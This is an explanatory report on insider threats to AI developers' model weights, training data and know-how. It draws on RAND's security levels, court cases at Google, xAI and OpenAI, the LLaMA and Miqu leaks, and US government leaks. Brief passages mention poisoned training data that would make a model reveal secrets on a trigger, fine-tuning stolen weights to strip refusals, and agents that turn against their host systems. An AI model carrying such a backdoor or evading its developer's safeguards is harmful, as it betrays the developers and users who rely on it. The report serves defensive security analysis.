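# Insider threats to AI training data and model weights, and what compartmentalization can achieve

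## What can an insider at an AI developer take or damage?

An insider threat is the possibility that someone an organization trusts will use their access in a way that harms it, on purpose or by mistake. Banks, hospitals and intelligence services have long faced this problem. It takes a particular form at companies that build large AI models, because much of what they own consists of digital files that are expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Researchers, engineers, contractors and automated programs need regular access to these files. The most valuable ones hold model weights and training data. Developers also depend on know-how about building good models, some of which isn't recorded in any file.

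### Weights, training data and know-how

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers. During training, a program adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text or solves tasks well. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has a copy and knows the architecture (the plan by which the numbers fit together) can run the model and alter it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that the weights of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model that anyone may download, take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. Moonshot AI's data sheet for the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, which comes to 1.4 terabytes before overheads.

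Copies of a model's weights exist in several places at once. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND distinguished five settings: the training run, research on the trained model, the company's own use of it, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations at other organizations. The people who work with the weights therefore include researchers who fine-tune a model (train it a little further for a particular purpose), engineers who keep the service running, and sometimes the staff of a cloud provider or customer. Few of them need to read the whole file, and many protective measures are based on that fact.

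A thief who gets the weights has a finished product without paying to develop it. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, estimated the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Training alone had cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also escapes supervision, because a developer can monitor what customers ask of its service but not what someone does with a private copy. A little fine-tuning then removes the refusals that the developer trained in. Nevo partly accepted that a stolen model soon becomes less useful in competition between countries as newer models appear, but he thought a theft could still be worth years of progress.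 A better model elsewhere doesn't stop someone from using the stolen one to do something terrible.

Training data is everything a model learns from: web text and code, licensed material, users' conversations, examples people write for training, and reinforcement learning tasks, which the model attempts and is scored on. It can take up far more space than the weights. *Motif 3* (2026), a model's technical report, gives about 12.5 trillion tokens for the main stage of training. At four or five bytes a token, roughly the usual figure for English, that is 50 to 60 terabytes of plain text. The stored data may be smaller, because the token count includes a passage again each time the model sees it.

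Most of that data would be of little value to a thief. Developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND observed, and a rival can do the same. The parts worth stealing are probably much smaller: the specially written examples, the reinforcement learning tasks, and the record of what the developer kept and discarded. Outside contractors help make some of this material, so people who aren't employees also know about it. Users' conversations are a separate case because their exposure would primarily harm the users.

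Know-how is the hardest of these assets to locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's work on weights, uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways to design and train models, improve them after their main training, and run them efficiently. This knowledge is spread across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Some techniques stay within a small research team, but many are useless until engineers and IT staff apply them, and each additional person who knows a technique could leak it.

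A tuning trick may fit in a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which someone could have revealed in a conversation at a party. Weights are at least protected by their size, because transferring terabytes takes time and a monitoring system can detect it.

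Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to use, whereas stolen know-how improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without them can still sell the know-how to someone who has them. The improvement can be large, because better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to an estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Weights also reveal some of the techniques used to create them, so stealing the weights may yield some of the know-how as well.

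### Theft and tampering

An insider can also do harm without taking anything. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, treats sabotage separately from espionage and theft, and lists deleting code to disrupt normal operations as an example. At an AI developer, someone with permission to change files could do subtler damage by altering the weights or the training code. They could also poison the training data by adding or changing examples so that the model learns something its developers didn't intend.

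Theft requires only read access and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice it. Tampering usually requires write access, and the damage stays in the company's systems, where it may reach products before anyone finds it. A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a terabyte file but does not prevent someone from poisoning the training data. Tampering can also enable theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poisoned data that would lead a deployed model to reveal secrets when a particular trigger appears.

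Much of the best-known work on AI security concerns theft. RAND's 2024 report excludes data poisoning and the protection of models against alteration, and its sequel covers them only where they affect secrecy. A developer could therefore meet a demanding RAND security level and still be vulnerable to sabotage by its own staff. For the broader *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, whose top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

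### Kinds of insider

CISA defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees, even after they leave.

Many insiders who cause harm do not mean to. CISA distinguishes negligence, in which a person knows the rule and ignores it, from accident, such as mistyping an address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. Talk is a particular danger for know-how, which a person can pass on in a sentence. The roughly 20 experts in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were most concerned about human intelligence (spying through people rather than machines), and the study's report singles out employees who let something slip in casual conversation or a conference presentation. This finding rests on the experts' judgment, not on a count of incidents.

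Disgruntled insiders act on a grievance, perhaps a missed promotion, a small bonus or a dismissal. They may leak or steal, and they are the most likely saboteurs among people with no outside backer. Employees who take material to a rival want a better start in their next job. CISA mentions people who took proprietary data in the false hope of advancing their careers. These employees are hard to spot because the files are often their own work, and they had good reason to open them. If they take know-how, there may be no copied file to detect, because they can remember it.

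States and criminal groups can also recruit someone who already has access. RAND's list of methods includes bribery and extortion, and Nevo added appeals to an ideology the employee believes in. A coerced insider may have been loyal for years, with a record that would pass any background check. CISA revised its advice in September 2026 to cover remote work, AI and hostile departures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Aviv Nahum, who runs a company in this business, welcomed the change because an insider may be under coercion or may not know that they are helping an attacker.

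A planted insider works for an outsider from the first day. A state or competitor arranges for its own person to apply for the job and get it, a method RAND calls candidate placement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such people difficult to detect even at a well-defended company.

The categories overlap, since an employee with a grievance is presumably easier to recruit than a contented one. AI agents that work with an employee's permissions raise a related problem. Gekker and colleagues want developers to study, among other risks, agents that turn against the systems they run on. But vetting and loyalty apply to people, so the term "insider" is best kept for them.

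### Four terms for control over access

Centralization means keeping an asset in one store, or a few, as when a hospital keeps its strong painkillers in one locked room instead of in a cupboard on every ward. It does not determine how many people can open the door, which may be five or five hundred, or how many hospitals keep their own stock.

Compartmentalization divides a company's information, computer systems and teams so that each person can reach only a part. It works like a hospital where each ward's nurses can open only their own ward's drawer, so a dishonest nurse or a stolen key exposes one drawer rather than all of them.

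Need-to-know limits access to trusted people whose current task requires it, and the access ends when the task does. For example, a qualified and honest nurse should open the drug drawer only if a patient in their care needs a drug from it today.

Two-person control requires a second person to approve the most dangerous actions. A nurse who takes out morphine, for example, needs a colleague to check and countersign, so a thief would need an accomplice. An AI developer might similarly require a second employee's approval before anyone can copy model weights to a new machine.

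### RAND's attacker categories and security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on which attackers it hopes to stop. RAND sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It matched each category with a security level for protecting weights, SL1 to SL5. A parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, covers know-how.

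| Level | Attackers | Rough size of one operation | Aim of the security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely to stop them |
| 2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely to stop most |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Likely to stop them |
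| 4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Likely to stop most |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly stop most |

The levels are based on interviews with about thirty experts, who agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5.

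RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates at Level 3 because robust defense against either takes a similar investment, even though a single unhappy researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate. The necessary measures overlap only in part, so SL3 includes both sets. An outsider who steals an employee's password or takes over an employee's laptop acts with that employee's permissions, so limits on insiders also restrict that outsider.

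Under this grouping, SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer at SL2 may keep out most opportunistic hackers but still lack adequate protection against its own staff.

SL3 does not cover every insider either. It is meant for people who act on their own account or with modest help. An employee recruited or planted by a foreign intelligence agency is part of an operation that may involve a hundred people, and RAND's definitions put such an operation at OC4 or above. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw much the same line for know-how. At their fourth level, where restrictions on ordinary work become severe, they discuss defenses against an operative whom a state has placed inside the company.

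## What have insiders at AI developers done so far?

Few insider cases at AI developers are publicly known. Three American court cases concern employees: Linwei Ding at Google, Xuechen Li at Elon Musk's xAI, and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. In two other incidents, outside recipients passed on weights that Meta and the French company Mistral had shared with them. Only Ding's case is known to have ended in a conviction. Most of the public information about Li and Alfozan comes from their accusers.

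### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers, particularly on making GPUs, the chips most of the industry uses for AI, run efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him authorized access to confidential material about the data centers' hardware and software and the AI models they supported.

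In May 2022 he began copying that material to a personal cloud account, and over the next year he moved more than 1,000 files. Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, was writing to him about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the following May he had founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding copied more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail.

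Ding took more than 2,000 pages of technical information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Prosecutors built their case on 105 of the documents, and their expert witnesses testified that these would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. The trade secrets did not include weights or training data. A cap on outgoing data might slow the theft of a model, but it would hardly have delayed someone taking 2,000 pages.

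Google logged employees' file transfers, ran a system meant to catch data leaving the network, and used software and analysts to look for suspicious logins. Yet it did not detect the first year of uploads as they happened. In December 2023 Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files.

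About three weeks later, after Ding had resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company only then suspended his access and searched his past network activity, where it found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. He had made the first one nineteen months earlier. According to the Justice Department, he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after the affidavit.

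It is hard to tell whether narrower access would have stopped Ding, because prosecutors and defense lawyers disagreed about how widely Google shared the documents. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported the defense's reply that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Ding's lawyers added that some documents had no confidentiality notice and that some of the information was already public in patents. Both sides had a legal reason to argue as they did, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The jury evidently thought Google's measures were reasonable, but its verdict does not establish how many people could open each file.

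If the defense was even roughly right, Google could have tightened access considerably. At least three of the seven categories of trade secret concerned TPUs, including the chips' internal specifications, while the indictment lists GPU software among Ding's duties. A strict need-to-know rule might have kept some of the TPU material from him, but not the GPU material, which was part of his work. Promptly investigating his transfers to a personal account, which went on for a year, would probably have limited the loss more than any change to his permissions.

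In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused a general acquittal or a new trial in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria described the theft in the ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

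Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

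It isn't clear that anyone else received the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell them, and The Wire China noted that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anybody. The harm the court could establish was therefore mostly potential, which may help explain the light sentence. This offers other developers little reassurance, because a thief with better contacts might pass the files on.

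### Xuechen Li and xAI

Li's case began as a civil suit, which xAI filed in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li joined in February 2024 as one of roughly the first 20 engineers and helped develop and train Grok, the company's language model. In July 2025 he received about $7 million in two payments from the sale of company stock. xAI alleges that he copied trade secrets to his own devices on the day of the second payment. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

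xAI dates its discovery to August 11, when staff carried out a routine review of security logs. Li had copied the files seventeen days earlier and had been gone for two weeks. In meetings on August 14 and 15, with a criminal defense lawyer present, he allegedly admitted the theft and the attempt to hide it, partly in a handwritten note. He then handed over devices and gave xAI permission to search them. But xAI also alleges that he had changed the password to an important account on the day it confronted him, and that he failed to disclose other accounts. If so, the company could not know how many copies existed, even with his apparent cooperation.

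These are only xAI's claims. Neither Li nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment when the suit became public. xAI did not name OpenAI as a defendant in that complaint or allege that Li ever worked there. It said the material was worth billions of dollars and years of research to a competitor, but a plaintiff has an incentive to give a high estimate.

Narrower access would probably have made little difference here. Someone who trains the main model in a very small founding team needs to see most of how it works, and Li had been there almost from the start. xAI was larger by July 2025, and he may still have had access to files he no longer needed for his job, but the complaint as reported doesn't show whether he did. A block on copying company files to personal devices would have been more likely to help.

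Many employers cut off or restrict access when someone gives notice, but Li allegedly did his copying before he gave notice, and so did Ding. An employer could watch data transfers more closely when an early employee sells a large stock holding, although most people who sell their stock don't intend to steal anything.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

The third case involves an audio recorder rather than files or weights. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found the recorder behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company reported it to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on October 9. OpenAI fired him. He faces one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. All the claims below about his conduct are allegations.

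Alfozan had ordinary employee access to the building but was not authorized to use that room. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it, according to Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, and they met there with one another, government officials and business partners. The FBI believes he planted the device on about September 28. The room had no camera at the time, though cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him nearby on several days that month. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and on October 5 it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second recording device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

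Nobody has shown that he obtained anything. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover any files from it, so it is unknown whether the device captured a conversation. In the first days of the investigation, the company also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

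The more novel allegations concern an AI tool that OpenAI provides for its staff. About six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked it which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he also used an internal tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A Saudi royal he was regularly in contact with had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

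Any employee might need to know the size of a meeting room or where visitors go. A person could have pieced together the same information from calendars and shared documents, but that would have taken longer and might have meant asking colleagues, who might have wondered why. The tool allegedly made the search quick and private. It also records what people ask, which in this case gave investigators evidence afterward. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the queries had raised any alarm before the discovery but had received no answer by publication.

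Formal permissions would not have stopped the alleged bugging, because Alfozan already lacked permission to be in the room. A door that opened only to authorized badges, a camera, or regular searches for devices might have. OpenAI could also have stopped the tool from drawing on executives' travel plans for people outside the relevant team, since an engineer has no obvious need for them. That might have made it harder for Alfozan to choose a target. But restrictions on files don't protect what executives say aloud to one another, which the recorder could have caught.

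The prosecution's case for espionage has weakened since October. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay whatever bail the court set. But on November 24 Tse agreed to release him, saying at the hearing that "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

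Alfozan is to pay half of his $1 million bond, and three friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), relaying a CNBC report. The wiretap charge still stands and does not depend on either theory.

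### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

In the two best-known cases of developers losing control of model weights, the leak came through people outside the company. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them and pass them on. The four models had nearly 120 billion parameters in total, which take up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect. It has not publicly identified the source of the leak.

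In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Users soon noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an older model. The leaked copy was compressed, and Mensch described it as watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden mark of a kind that can show where a copy came from. He did not say whether Mistral had used the mark to trace the leak. He responded to the posting with good humor, suggesting on the model's page that whoever had posted it might consider giving credit.

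Both leaks were easy to detect because the leakers published the files, but the published copies could not be recalled. No prosecution over either leak is publicly known.

Restrictions on Meta's or Mistral's own staff would have changed nothing, but the number of outside recipients did matter. As an illustration, if each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one of 20 recipients leaks it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. With 500 recipients, it is over 99 percent. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting outsiders send queries to the model, but that gives researchers who want to study or modify the weights themselves little of what they need. In July 2023, Meta instead gave up trying to keep the weights secret and released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

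### Has anyone stolen a developer's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks fit this finding if theft means taking weights without authorized access, because the apparent source of each leak had received a legitimate copy. The difference matters little to the developer, since strangers could run and alter the model either way.

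In the cases public as of early December 2026, still nobody has confirmed that an insider stole the weights of a leading model. In the 2026 court cases, Ding's convictions concern chips and data center software, and OpenAI has reported no sign that Alfozan took weights.

The absence of a confirmed theft may mean that weights are hard to steal because of their size and developers' monitoring. It may also mean that the people who have taken them kept quiet. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because the leakers wanted others to have the models. An intelligence service would not want to share its copy and could use it in secret for years. The absence of a confirmed theft is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and posted it online, but much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one.

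### What the public record leaves out

The discovery in each of the three employee cases could easily have come later or not at all. Google learned of a public appearance in Beijing, xAI's staff reviewed the right logs, and someone at OpenAI looked behind a television. Ding might have kept his files undetected for much longer if he had stayed away from investor conferences. None of these methods would have revealed know-how that someone took away in memory.

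Companies also decide whether the public hears about a case. xAI had a commercial reason to sue a researcher who was leaving for a competitor. Other developers may prefer to dismiss someone quietly, since a trial can raise embarrassing questions, as it did for Google when Ding's lawyers described its confidentiality labels to a jury. If developers noticed half of all serious incidents and one in five of those became public, three known cases would imply thirty incidents in total. Nobody knows either rate, so the true number could be close to three or far above thirty.

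Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, whose article AsiaOne carried, that staff had warned for years that controls were so loose that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information relatively easily. One concern was a shared repository that held most of the company's code. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that its recent actions show its security program is working. The warnings are evidence that sensitive information could be taken, but they don't establish that anyone took it.

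The record is probably also skewed toward cases with a foreign connection, because these attract the FBI and the press. Even so, prosecutors have not proved a state's involvement in either criminal case. Chhabria found insufficient evidence of intent to benefit the Chinese government, and Tse has seen no proof that Alfozan was spying for Saudi Arabia. The proven cases therefore include no insiders recruited or planted by an intelligence service, who worry security experts most and have the most help in avoiding discovery.

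Publicly known cases of sabotage are even rarer than cases of theft, though an intern interfered with model training at ByteDance in 2024. Sabotage may also be harder to detect. An employee who steals files may reveal the theft by using them, as Ding did when he pitched his company to investors. A saboteur has nothing to sell or show, and colleagues may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault of the kind that interrupts large training runs.

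## What do leaks from shared government databases show?

Governments are sometimes more open than companies about how an insider succeeded, because legislators demand it. The United States has held official inquiries into several leaks much larger than any known at an AI developer. In four of these leaks, one person with a security clearance copied secrets from a data store shared by many colleagues: Chelsea Manning in the Army, Edward Snowden at the National Security Agency (NSA), Joshua Schulte at the CIA, and Jack Teixeira in the Air National Guard.

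### Chelsea Manning and the diplomatic cables

Manning was a 22-year-old Army private who worked as an intelligence analyst at a base in Iraq. The job gave Manning access to SIPRNet, a network that works like a private internet for material classified up to Secret. Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, told the Senate that SIPRNet connected about 2,000 Defense Department locations and between 400,000 and 500,000 of the department's users. Officials had put more and more information on such networks since the attacks of September 2001, which many people blamed on agencies' failure to share what they knew. One addition was Net-Centric Diplomacy, a database of State Department cables (reports and instructions sent between Washington and its embassies). It dated from 2006, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011).

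Manning copied files from these stores in early 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. At a hearing printed as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), Senator Susan Collins said Manning took about 260,000 cables and 90,000 intelligence reports. Her total seems to omit the 400,000 reports on the Iraq war that WikiLeaks also released. Collins was baffled that the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months, when her credit card company could detect an unusual charge almost immediately. No alarm went off, but Manning described the leak to a former hacker in an online chat, and he reported her in May 2010, about five months after the first large downloads.

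Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told the senators that "we took a risk". Commanders in Iraq wanted troops to move data quickly between American and allied systems, so they left the disc drives on classified computers open. About 40 percent of the systems in the United States had monitoring software by then, but the patched-together networks in Iraq had none. In its own studies, the Pentagon blamed its reliance on removable discs and drives, unclear responsibility for insider threats, and a limited ability to notice strange behavior on the network. A separate Army inquiry found that Manning's immediate supervisors had not followed the procedures for the secure area where she worked, CBS News reported. A mental health specialist had advised against sending her to Iraq.

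Collins also asked why an analyst in Iraq could read cables about countries unrelated to her work. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, replied that the Pentagon had asked for the cables and paid for the transfer. His department thought it would be dangerous to decide which soldier should see which cable, so it left that to the receiving agency. The State Department assumed that the Pentagon was controlling access, but the Pentagon evidently hadn't decided who should see what either, and had opened the database to nearly everyone on the network.

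The loss was limited because the database held only some of the cables. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* quotes Kennedy's figures for the period, which were about 250,000 cables posted to SIPRNet and 2.4 million sent through other systems. Manning took roughly all of the SIPRNet cables, which made up less than a tenth of the total.

Takai and Ferguson warned that matching access to each person's role would work better for some jobs than others. It could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, described a possible compromise, a searchable index that would show a cable's subject line but not its text. A reader who needed the cable would request it through their own agency. Someone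 who copied the index would have only a list of subjects and would need to make a great many requests to get the cables themselves.

### Edward Snowden at the NSA

Snowden worked for Dell, a contractor, as a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. Systems administrators can often open other people's files because they need that access to keep computers running. The NSA had about 1,000 of them, according to Keith Alexander, its director at the time. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates the start of Snowden's mass downloading to July 12, 2012, and estimates that he removed more than 1.5 million documents from two classified networks. Booz Allen Hamilton, by then his employer, began looking for him on June 3, 2013, nearly eleven months after the committee's start date, when he failed to return from leave. The first newspaper story appeared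 two days later.

None of his methods required advanced skills. He began with two common download tools that the NSA provided for copying files over unreliable connections, and wrote short scripts to fetch numbered web pages one after another. Next he used his administrator privileges to search his colleagues' personal drives. He also persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials, which gave him access to material that his own did not. One of these colleagues later lost his security clearance and resigned.

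Moving large batches of files between servers was part of Snowden's job, so the volume he copied set off no alerts. A fellow administrator asked why Snowden's personal drive was unusually full, but he gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The NSA recorded what users did on its ordinary desktop computers, but Snowden's workstation was a physical computer that mostly displayed a virtual one, and the committee found that this setup left a loophole in the monitoring. In March 2013 he moved to an analyst's job that gave him wider access but no such workstation. To get documents out, he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours, though he had no work reason to be there.

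The committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced the loss or prevented it: automatically detecting the download tools, disabling disc and USB drives for staff who didn't need them, and requiring two people for transfers to removable media. The NSA adopted similar measures afterwards, though several were late.

Much else in the committee's account is disputed. Snowden says the July 2012 downloads were part of moving files from Maryland to Hawaii for work, as emptywheel's *Working Thread HPSCI's Full Unbelievably Shitty Snowden Report* (2016) noted. If he is right, the undetected period was shorter. Committee staff did not interview him or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) pointed out that much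 of the explanation of how he took the documents remains secret, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Snowden has also called the government's count of documents too high. The count is an estimate of how many he copied, which is weak evidence of how many anyone else received. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned fewer than 1,500 of the estimated 1.5 million documents. The criticism of the security measures is better supported than the count, because it depends mostly on how the NSA had set up its own computers.

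### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

Schulte was a software engineer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which wrote programs for breaking into foreign computers. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the center's files under the name Vault 7, starting with nearly 9,000 documents and files, by TechTarget's count. The material came from DevLAN, the network on which the engineers built their tools. According to an early FBI search warrant application, fewer than 200 people used DevLAN, a tiny fraction of the number on SIPRNet.

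CIA investigators judged that an employee had taken the data in the spring of 2016 and put the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, according to the agency's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017). The range is wide because DevLAN had no monitoring of what users did and no robust record of server activity. For the same reason, the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. The task force wrote that if a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

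The task force found that engineers shared administrator passwords, that nothing effective stopped them from using removable drives, and that every user could access old data indefinitely. The center had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments. Yet DevLAN had met all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA had protected its main office network well but let individual units run their own systems for speed. In the task force's view, the center's culture "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security".

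Senator Ron Wyden, who made the redacted findings public in 2020, also blamed the exemption of intelligence agencies from the cybersecurity rules that bind the rest of the government. He called the exemption a mistake in his covering letter.

There had also been warnings about a person, but the relevant information was split among medical staff, personnel officers, security officers and line managers, who didn't always put it together. At trial, prosecutors described an engineer in conflict with a colleague and his managers. The managers had taken away some of his administrator privileges, but he found a way to restore them, copied the backups and deleted logs to hide what he had done. His first trial ended in March 2020 with a hung jury on the main charges (FCW, *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks*, 2020). A second jury convicted him in 2022. He is serving a 40-year sentence,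 which also covers possession of child sexual abuse images.

DevLAN's "Gold folder" held the finished versions of all the center's tools. WikiLeaks hinted that it had much more than it had released, but the task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network, and at several terabytes it was harder to copy out. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when the folder contained newer ones that were easier to use. This evidence is indirect, and the investigators admitted that they were making educated guesses without proper logs. Still, it suggests that a better-protected store inside a badly run network can stay secure when an insider steals from the rest of the network.

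### Jack Teixeira and the Discord leaks

Teixeira had the most junior technical role of the four. He was a "Cyber Transport Systems Apprentice" in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, according to the U.S. Air Force (2023). He helped maintain communications networks at an intelligence unit on Cape Cod, where he could read intelligence on the same top secret network that Snowden had copied from a decade earlier. More than a million Americans held top secret clearances, though not all of them could use that network.

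In 2022, he began sharing what he found with friends on Discord, an online chat service popular with gamers. The volume was tiny compared with the other cases. The Washington Times (2023) reported more than 40 images of classified material, and he also shared passages he had retyped. But many of the documents were recent and concerned the war in Ukraine, so the leak still caused a diplomatic crisis. The government found out in April 2023, after other users had spread the images, and the FBI arrested him on April 13. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

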